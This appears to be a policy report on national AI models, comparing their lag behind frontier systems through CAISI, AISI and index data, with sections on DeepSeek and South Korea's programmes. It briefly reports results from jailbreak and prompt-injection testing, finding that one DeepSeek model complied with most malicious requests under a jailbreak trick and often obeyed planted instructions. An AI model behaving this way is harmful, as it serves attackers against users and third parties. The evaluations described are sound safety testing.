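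Low marginal risk offers little reassurance in these cases. Williams and colleagues observe that accidents are likely to increase with the number of users, so a riskier model elsewhere does not protect a ministry from the one it has installed. But this is mostly a reason to test reliability and security, and it does not show that the ministry needs to know whether its translation model could help with a biological weapon.

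The last argument particular to states is that a government unable to test its own model cannot judge foreign ones. Testing either requires the same specialists, practice networks and private question sets. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that state testers may also hold national security information that the companies lack. A government could instead rely on an ally's results, but even the UK's access to models has proved fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) reports that the institute regained access after 17 days. It argues that some uses, especially in critical infrastructure, will require domestic firms able to evaluate models to a high standard.

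A country's testers can acquire these skills without a national model by practicing on DeepSeek's models, which they can download. A national model would give them better access, because the government can obtain the training data and question the people who built it.

### Testing now and being able to test

A government can accept that it now needs the ability to run full tests, including expert red-teaming and human trials, without accepting that today's national models need them. People often merge these two claims. A government that accepted only the first would employ skilled testers and still give Apertus only a short examination.

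Few people defend the first claim outright. Bengio and colleagues come closest when they write that developers of open-weight models should not release them without evaluating the risks, including those from fine-tuning. They make no exception for weak models, but they do not ask for human trials on every model, and their report makes no specific policy recommendations. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) calls for extensive safety analysis of any sovereign model, but it focuses on how easily people can get past a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release, but they ask only for simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier.

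The second claim has clearer supporters. Scale AI wants the US government to have a standing, independent ability to assess models before the risks arrive, though the company builds and runs evaluations and would probably gain from the work. Germany is acting on the same idea with its decision to found an institute. NTIA supported the second claim without the first in 2024, when it recommended leaving then-current open models unrestricted while the government kept its own experts. But the United States and Germany are large countries, and a small one might reasonably share an institute with its neighbours.

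An occasional full test of a harmless national model can give testers practice, even if everyone expects it to find nothing dangerous. If the testers cannot get the model to perform as well as its own developers can, they are not ready to test a stronger one. South Korea's institute already examines domestic and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents, according to 정 (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

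## How far behind the frontier national models are

A government that knows how far its models lag behind the frontier can estimate how long it has to train testers. Several groups have measured this lag for the leading Chinese open-weight models, and their results range from two months to about eight. South Korea's national models appear to be further behind, with a lag of roughly 7 to 15 months on a widely used index. No government appears to have published a figure for any national model's lag.

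### Turning test scores into months

A single test says little about lag. Every strong model scores near 100% on an easy one, and every model scores near zero on a very hard one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore combines many tests by item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. Models take the place of students, and tasks take the place of exam questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) worked as follows:

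1. Testers ran the models on the same tasks, with the same supporting software and the same limits on how much text a model could process. The analysis drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models.
2. Each model has an unknown ability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference: 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.
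3. A computer searched for the abilities and difficulties that best explained the actual successes and failures. Five domains counted equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
4. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.
5. It then looked for the earlier American model with about the same ability and counted the months between the two releases. It also drew a trend line through each country's record-setting models.

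GPT-5.5 from OpenAI scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance. The two models look almost equal on easy tasks, because if DeepSeek solves 95% of them, GPT-5.5 solves 99.6%.

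### Measurements of the leading Chinese models

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. The choice of tests explains most of this disagreement, as some of CAISI's scores show:

| Test (% solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
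|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Capture the flag (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek scores close to Opus 4.6 in the first three rows. The gap is wider in the other three, which DeepSeek's report left out. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train on its tasks.

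CAISI is an American agency and might have an interest in making a Chinese model look weak. To guard against this, it fixed its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. Epoch AI, a private organization, got a similar result. Its Capabilities Index puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.7 and GPT-5 at 150.0, although the margins of error are several points wide.

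CAISI next examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as comparable to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were at most two months old. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored only 42% on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6.

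A lag of four months can still leave a wide gap in ability. By June, GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier of February, but it scored well below the leading models on ExploitBench, one of CAISI's cyber tests. In this test, a model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earned 57%.

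The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models did on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technically minded person with little security experience, and eight typically call for an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

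AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then.

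Based on both kinds of test, AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The institute did not try hard to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The test network also had no active defenders, so the result does not show how either model would do against a well-guarded company.

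The most recent figure, 64 days, is also the shortest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model to when the open model's weights were released. The 64-day figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September.

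### Why the figures differ

The figures differ partly because they are calculated up to different dates. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days by December 3, because the count grows by one each day until the developer replaces the model. A programme that releases a model once a year will therefore be much further behind just before a release than just after one.

The estimated lag also depends on how one converts index points to months. Since January 2026, the average gap has been four months and 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a big release, the gap in points is large even if the follower has matched a model only a few months old.

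Mozilla's estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months is based on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). For open models, it has doubled every 3.9 months, so the lag would shrink if both trends continued.

How far a model lags also depends on the skill. Mozilla found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, led in building websites and came within half a point of the best closed model on a test of command-line work. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

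Long tasks tend to widen the gap because errors accumulate. Suppose one model completes each step of an attack with 95% reliability and another with 90%. Over 32 steps, the first would finish 19% of attempts and the second only 3%. This may be why AISI measured a longer lag on its network than on its short tasks. AISI cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going.

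The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap repeatedly opens when a leading laboratory finds a new method and closes when the others work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era. In Epoch AI's longer record, which begins in 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. AISI therefore warns that its measured gap of 4 to 7 months does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

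### K-EXAONE 2.0 beside the Chinese models

All the models measured so far come from companies whose models fall outside the definition of a national model. K-EXAONE 2.0 is the best-documented national model. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* compares it on 24 benchmarks with Chinese models, including GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both came out in April 2026, more than three months before K-EXAONE 2.0.

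| Test | K-EXAONE 2.0 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.2 | 86.2 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 18.3 | 31.0 | 37.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 68.2 | 73.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 43.8 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional knowledge) | 69.1 | 75.8 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI-MRCR (retrieval from long texts) | 94.4 | 71.5 | 92.9 |

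Two of the 24 benchmarks measure content safety. On the other 22, K-EXAONE 2.0 beats GLM-5.1 on four and DeepSeek V4 Pro on only one, which tests retrieving details from long texts. It trails both models on two of the three Korean benchmarks, so its focus on Korean has not made up for its lower general ability. The gap is especially wide on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark in this set most similar to the work of attacking a computer network.

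LG's figures look reliable. For the first K-EXAONE, LG reports 79.1% on the science questions and Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* reports 78.3%. Both report 30.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

LG and CAISI both use GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, so K-EXAONE 2.0 can be placed roughly on CAISI's scale. In LG's published figures, DeepSeek's odds of success on each test are nearly twice K-EXAONE's, a gap of about 116 points. That would put K-EXAONE 2.0 near 680, compared with 800 for DeepSeek and for GPT-5, which CAISI found similar. The frontier gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, it would have passed 680 in June 2025, about two months before GPT-5 and almost 14 months before K-EXAONE 2.0 came out. This estimate rests on only two tests, and the lag is longer if progress was slower before GPT-5.

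### Estimating lag from the Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives a second estimate of the gap, and it covers all four models from the second round of South Korea's contest. In August 2026, Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37 and SK's 35, while K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31 (Kim, 2026). Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The scores of three older models help estimate when the frontier passed the Korean scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 (high)とo3* gives an estimated 30 for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 35 for GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 55 in an update by Artificial Analysis (2026). K-EXAONE's score of 31 is one-fifth of the way from o3's score to GPT-5's. OpenAI released those two models 113 days apart, so if the frontier rose evenly between them, it reached 31 about 23 days after o3's release, in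 early May 2025. LG released K-EXAONE on July 31, 2026, almost 15 months later.

The same calculation works for the other three, which also came out in July. The table counts to the end of that month.

| Model | Index score | Frontier reached it (estimate) | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG AI Research) | 31 | May 2025 | 15 months |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 35 | August 2025 | 12 months |
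| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 37 | September 2025 | 11 months |
| Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) | 47 | January 2026 | 7 months |

These estimates could be off by a few months. The frontier does not rise evenly, and another model may have passed 31 before or after early May. Artificial Analysis also revised the index between the older scores and the Korean ones, which raised scores slightly and makes the Korean lags look shorter. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 44 gives a lag of just under five months by this method, but CAISI measured eight. A government that ran CAISI's tests on the Korean models might therefore find longer lags than the table shows.

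The differences among the four are large. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) write in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that, in their experience, a ten-point gap on this index has almost always meant a step change in ability, such as the one from GPT-4o to o1. Motif 3 is 16 points ahead of K-EXAONE 2.0, so the Korean lag depends heavily on which model is used to measure it. The three models that the ministry still supports have the longest lags. Upstage has also released Solar Pro 4, which scored 42, according to Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026).

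Other national models have scored lower. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2* lists the first K-EXAONE at 22 and K2-V2, an older model from the United Arab Emirates, at 14. o3 had reached about 30 by April 2025, so the frontier passed both levels before then. The first K-EXAONE came out at the end of December 2025, so it lagged by more than eight months, but a more precise estimate would need older reference scores. This method can estimate the lag of Apertus 1.5, K2 Horizon and Chariot-1 only if they have scores on the same version of the index.

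### Is the lag growing?

Lee reports that when the second-round results came out, South Korea's second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the gap between the contest's models and the world's best had narrowed. That is true of Motif 3, which was 16 points behind the leader, but it appears to be wrong for LG's K-EXAONE. The first version was about 24 points behind the frontier at release, assuming the frontier rose evenly that winter, and version 2.0 was 32 points behind.

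LG gained 9 points in the seven months between the two versions, or about 1.3 points a month. The frontier gained at about the same rate from o3 to GPT-5, but at about 2.4 points a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At 1.3 points a month, LG would reach GPT-5.5's level in early 2028, and its lag would have grown from 15 months to about 22. The lag would still be growing more slowly than time passes, so LG would continue to approach any fixed hazardous threshold. However, two releases are weak evidence of a trend, and LG has since reported a large improvement in version 2.5.

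### Scores that do not compare

Newer index scores are far lower, but they aren't evidence of a decline. Opper's *K-EXAONE 2.0* lists the model at 7.6, apparently on version 5 of the index, which has much harder tests. The model scores 1% on one of the new coding tests and zero on another. Raschka (2026) warns in the notes to an online gallery of models that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Comparing 7.6 with GPT-5's 35 therefore wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of the lag.

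The index also leaves out much of what national models are for. Its tests are mainly in English, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company measures multilingual ability separately. A model could be the best available for Romansh and still score poorly. This matters less for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker's program works the same way whatever language the attacker speaks.

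Some estimates put national models closer to the frontier. In late 2025 Microsoft put LG's Exaone 4.0 from South Korea 5.9 months behind GPT-5, France's Mistral Medium 1.2 at 7 months and the UK's Gemma 3 at 7.7, according to KMJournal. Gemma's nationality is debatable, since Epoch AI counts its developer, Google DeepMind, as American. The Exaone estimate is for an older model, and K-EXAONE 2.0's results since then do not support a lag that short.

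### The missing government measurements

CAISI's two evaluations and AISI's cyber study don't cover any national models, and the Korean institute listed the models it tested without giving results. Estimates of how far national models trail the frontier therefore rely on developers' scores and a commercial index, neither of which measures how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

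A model's overall lag is a poor guide to its lag in a particular dangerous capability. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. K-EXAONE 2.0 may be further behind in cybersecurity than overall, based on its Terminal-Bench score, but the cybersecurity version that the South Korean government plans could reverse that. AISI says that its findings do not carry over to other capabilities, so nobody can infer a model's lag in biology from its lag in cybersecurity.

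CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, tested the model on its own cloud servers, and published the results about a month after the model's release. The weights of K-EXAONE 2.0 and Apertus are also public, so CAISI, AISI or the Korean institute could test either model the same way without asking its developer.

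## DeepSeek's rise and whether national programmes can repeat it

DeepSeek's reputation for catching up fast comes from two open-weight models that came close to the leading American systems. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. Within a month, in January 2025, it released R1, which it had built on V3 and trained to work through hard problems step by step before answering. If a national programme could catch up as quickly, its government might face a hazardous model much sooner than it would expect from how far its earlier models lagged behind the frontier.

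### What V3 cost and why it was cheap

V3's final training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Nearly all of those hours went on the main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text over about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

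The famous $5.6 million figure covers less than many readers assumed. It was calculated by multiplying chip hours by a rental price, so it leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek also excluded its earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Two of V3's main components came from the company's previous model, V2, so DeepSeek had already paid for much of their development.

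DeepSeek saved computing power and memory in several ways:

- Mixture of experts. V3 contains many small sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, or 5.5%, for any one token.
- Latent attention. While a language model writes, it stores data about all the earlier tokens, which can fill a chip's memory. V3 compresses this data.
- Low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster and takes less memory.
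- Multi-token prediction. In training, V3 had to predict more than just the next token, which improved its results.
- Overlapping work. Chips in a cluster constantly exchange data. DeepSeek scheduled these exchanges to run during the calculations, so that the chips spent less time idle.

V3 was efficient, but the computing it needed was in line with standard estimates. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for training compute to V3 and estimates about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's figure is therefore believable, and another competent team with similar chips should need a similar amount of computing.

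### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed about four months later. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in its simplest form, for a trial version called R1-Zero:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
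2. A program gave each answer a reward, r, mainly for being correct.
3. Each answer then received a score relative to the other 15: (r − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.
4. Training made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. On a hard question, each of the few correct answers therefore has a much stronger effect than each wrong one. This training requires only questions whose answers a program can check, not human examples of good reasoning.

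During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added training stages to produce R1. R1 had the same base model as V3, but a government that had tested V3 in December would have had a poor idea of what R1 could do in January.

### An unexpected model and a late evaluation

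American export rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so it designed the H800, a version with slower connections, to comply with them. Many observers expected such limits to keep Chinese developers well behind. R1 surprised investors, and on January 27, 2025, a week after its release, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion. But R1 had caught up on tests more than in practical use. Looking back, Cloutier and colleagues write that no one used it for economically valuable work.

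Security companies such as Cisco were trying to get past R1's refusals within two weeks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, took more than eight months. It published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, through its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI compared R1, an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

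- The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less to use on average.
- R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its refusals. The American models complied with 8%.
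- AI agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that someone had planted to divert them from their task.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to examine Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason for caution about the framing, though the cybersecurity scores, which NIST also published in a later evaluation of another Chinese model, are more informative:

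| Model | Released | Cybench (%) | CVE-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 73.5 | 65.6 |

Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications. R1-0528, only an update to R1, more than doubled its Cybench score in four months. All three DeepSeek models were still far behind GPT-5, and these scores give no reason to think that the late evaluation caused any harm. But if R1 had been hazardous, people would have been downloading it for eight months before the US government published a measurement. CAISI has since become much faster, and took only about a month with GLM-5.2.

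### Which of DeepSeek's advantages a state has

DeepSeek had chips, an experienced team, private money and good methods, some its own and some already published. It may also have learned from OpenAI's models. South Korea has tried hardest to assemble the same things with public support.

A strong national programme can now get enough chips to repeat V3. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026) reports that a South Korean official valued six months' use of the chips the science ministry lends each team in its contest at about 40 billion won. That is about $30 million, or five times the reported cost of V3's final training.

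LG AI Research has in effect already more than matched DeepSeek's V3, though it did so a year later, when the frontier had advanced. It trained the first K-EXAONE, released at the end of December 2025, with 1.52 × 10^24 operations, according to LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026). A common estimate of training compute is six times the active parameters times the number of tokens. For K-EXAONE, this gives 6 × 23 billion × 11 trillion, which matches LG's figure. For V3, it gives 3.3 × 10^24. LG therefore used less than half as much compute as DeepSeek, and its model scored 79.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 59.1% for V3. Part of the gain comes from step-by-step reasoning, which K-EXAONE uses and V3 does not.

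The methods are the easiest part to obtain. LG's K-EXAONE uses a mixture of experts, multi-token prediction and 8-bit training, all of which DeepSeek had described publicly. LG had mostly built smaller models, with tens of billions of parameters, because South Korea was short of chips and data centres. Once the state supplied chips, LG could build a much larger model without inventing a new design. But every other developer can read the same papers, so published methods help a programme follow the leaders more than overtake them.

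A team is harder to assemble. DeepSeek had built several models before V3, and LG had its earlier EXAONE series. A state without such a company has to recruit one person at a time. South Korea wants to bring back 20 leading AI experts from abroad by offering each of them up to 1.5 billion won (about $1.1 million) a year, according to Money Today's *15 billion won per person, come back to Korea* (2026).

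The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, so the company never had to satisfy a ministry. The closest South Korean counterpart is Motif Technologies, which has a small research staff and joined the contest only in February 2026. Lee reports that by August, Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first among models from outside the United States and China. Critics suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry still eliminated Motif because it rated the model lower for usability. A government that tests only the models it still supports could therefore miss the domestic developer most likely to produce an unexpectedly capable model.

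### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models. It trained several small models on R1's answers, which made them better at reasoning, and used an R1 model to improve V3.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which would have broken OpenAI's terms of use. DeepSeek says it trained the V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of that training. It concedes that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This explanation covers only the base model, and outsiders cannot easily reconcile the two companies' accounts.

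A national programme can also distil, and can do so legally if it uses an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Distilling takes far less computing power than the programme would need to discover the same abilities through its own experiments, so a government that tracks only large chip purchases could miss a sudden improvement. Some national programmes go further and build directly on foreign weights.

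But some lag is unavoidable with distillation, because a developer can start copying a model only once it can use that model. The owner of a closed model can also hide the model's reasoning, limit the number of requests or block accounts that appear to be collecting training data. And the people running a programme meant to make a country independent of foreign suppliers may find it awkward to admit where its model's abilities came from.

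### South Korea's moving target

The South Korean project began in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scores about 30 on the Intelligence Index, which the ministry uses in its assessment. The target would then have been 28.5, and all four models in the second round passed it a year later, with scores from 31 to 47. But by August 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 63, which raised the target to about 60. The best of the three surviving models scored 37, or 59% of the leader's score, while Motif 3, which had been eliminated, scored 47, or 75%.

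An index score is a crude way to define "95 percent", but the scores give both sides of the argument over testing some support. The teams fell short of a target that rose with the frontier. But they took only about a year to match the models that led the world when they started, and the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous does not rise with the frontier.

South Korea's second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Claude Mythos Preview had prompted a review in April 2026. Companies and experts agreed that the competition had changed, and the ministry concluded that the existing project was too small. Ryu said that the government had always described the project as a game with a "moving target". Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the lawmaker Han Dong-hoon did not accept this. Han pointed out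 that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy".

The government now has two programmes, the existing contest and a new frontier programme. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that it should bring the finalists' models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide, as Lee reports. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the frontier programme is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion for training data. The state will take a share in the venture, and the companies must match its investment. Companies from outside the contest can also apply, according to Jie (2026) in *Korea bets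 W4.7tr on frontier AI*, so Motif could return.

The state's share alone is more than 600 times the $5.6 million reported cost of V3's final training. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because much of this money would pay for chips that the venture could use for years. Even so, the gap shows that V3's figure is a poor guide to the cost of staying near the frontier in 2027.

The frontier programme's aim is also more modest than its name suggests. Nam says the goal is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models, which trail the frontier by some months. The programme could fully meet this goal and still produce a model behind the frontier, though it would be far closer to the frontier than K-EXAONE 2.0.

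### A programme that stayed behind

The United Arab Emirates is not short of money, but K2-V2, from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, scores less than half as high as o3 on the Intelligence Index. MBZUAI's newer K2 Horizon models may have narrowed the gap. The university makes its models fully open to help other researchers, which is a different goal from building the most capable model.

State backing therefore predicts very little by itself. K2-V2, K-EXAONE and Motif 3 are all national models, but Motif 3's score is more than three times K2-V2's. To judge whether its own programme could make a sudden jump, a government would do better to look at the team, its computing power and its goals.

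### What could slow the followers

Chips are the most obvious limit. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Chinese developers had been avoiding the import limits by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

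Longer gaps between releases add to the lag even if each new model is as good as before. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases once a year. However, the Moonshot estimate is conditional and anonymous. DeepSeek's history is also a reason not to rely on chip limits, because the company made V3 under an earlier version of them.

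The rule does not target South Korea, which plans to buy its processors from Nvidia. It could still slow national programmes indirectly, because other countries will have less to copy and distil if Chinese companies publish fewer strong models. But the South Korean frontier programme measures itself against those models, so the standard it has to meet would also rise more slowly.

Rising costs are likely to hold back more countries than export rules will. The South Korean ministry asked the companies in its contest whether to aim for a middling model or one that could compete with the leaders. They answered that competing at the frontier would take something like the new programme. Few other governments are likely to spend $3.5 billion on such a programme, and a country that gives up will quickly fall further behind.

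Public programmes also lose time to politics. South Korea redesigned its effort little more than a year after starting it, and in October 2026 it had still not decided which companies would lead the frontier programme or how the investment would work. Such delays are unpredictable, so governments should not rely on them for safety.

### How much warning a government could expect

A jump that needs a lot of new computing power is hard for a public programme to hide. South Korea presented its frontier plan in early October 2026, five months before the planned start. Even if every processor were ready on the first day and the team finished a model in three months, which would be very fast, the government would have had about eight months' notice. A private developer such as DeepSeek does not have to announce its plans, so its government may get much less notice.

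Developers give less warning when they train an existing model further. R1-0528 came four months after R1, and LG trained K-EXAONE 2.5 for only eight weeks beyond version 2.0. A programme can also improve suddenly in one field while its general ability stays behind. South Korea has chosen a group led by Naver Cloud, which lost in the first round of the contest, to build a model specialised in cybersecurity, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). The announcement gives advance notice of the model but doesn't indicate how capable it will be.

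Governments can get an earlier signal by watching the frontier. When a leading model reaches a hazardous level, every government whose programme is behind can start estimating when its own models will reach it. The South Korean models of July 2026 lagged by about 7 to 15 months, whereas DeepSeek had its own reasoning model about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. A government that plans for a year and gets four months loses two-thirds of its time to prepare. That pace is not typical, even for DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was about eight months behind by NIST's measure. But four months is a sensible figure to plan for in a country that is about to multiply its programme's computing power, since the lag of its earlier models is a poor guide to the lag of a much larger project.

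The count is useful only if someone measures the right skill. Z.ai published no cybersecurity benchmark results for GLM-5.2, as NIST notes, although the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in that field at release. CAISI could find this out only after the release. A government that lends a developer its chips can ask for a copy of the model during training.

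## Whether models behind the frontier already reach hazardous levels

To estimate when its own models will become hazardous, a government first needs to know when frontier models did. The best available evidence comes from the leading developers, which publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and announce when they start treating a model as having reached one. They first did so for biology in mid-2025. Several South Korean models now match the general ability of frontier models from about that time, which puts them close to the biology threshold or just past it. In cybersecurity, attackers already use models that trail the frontier, mostly to exploit weaknesses that their victims could have fixed.

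### How developers define a hazardous level

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has separate thresholds for known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. The threshold for known weapons covers a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The threshold for new weapons is higher, and covers a model that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19.

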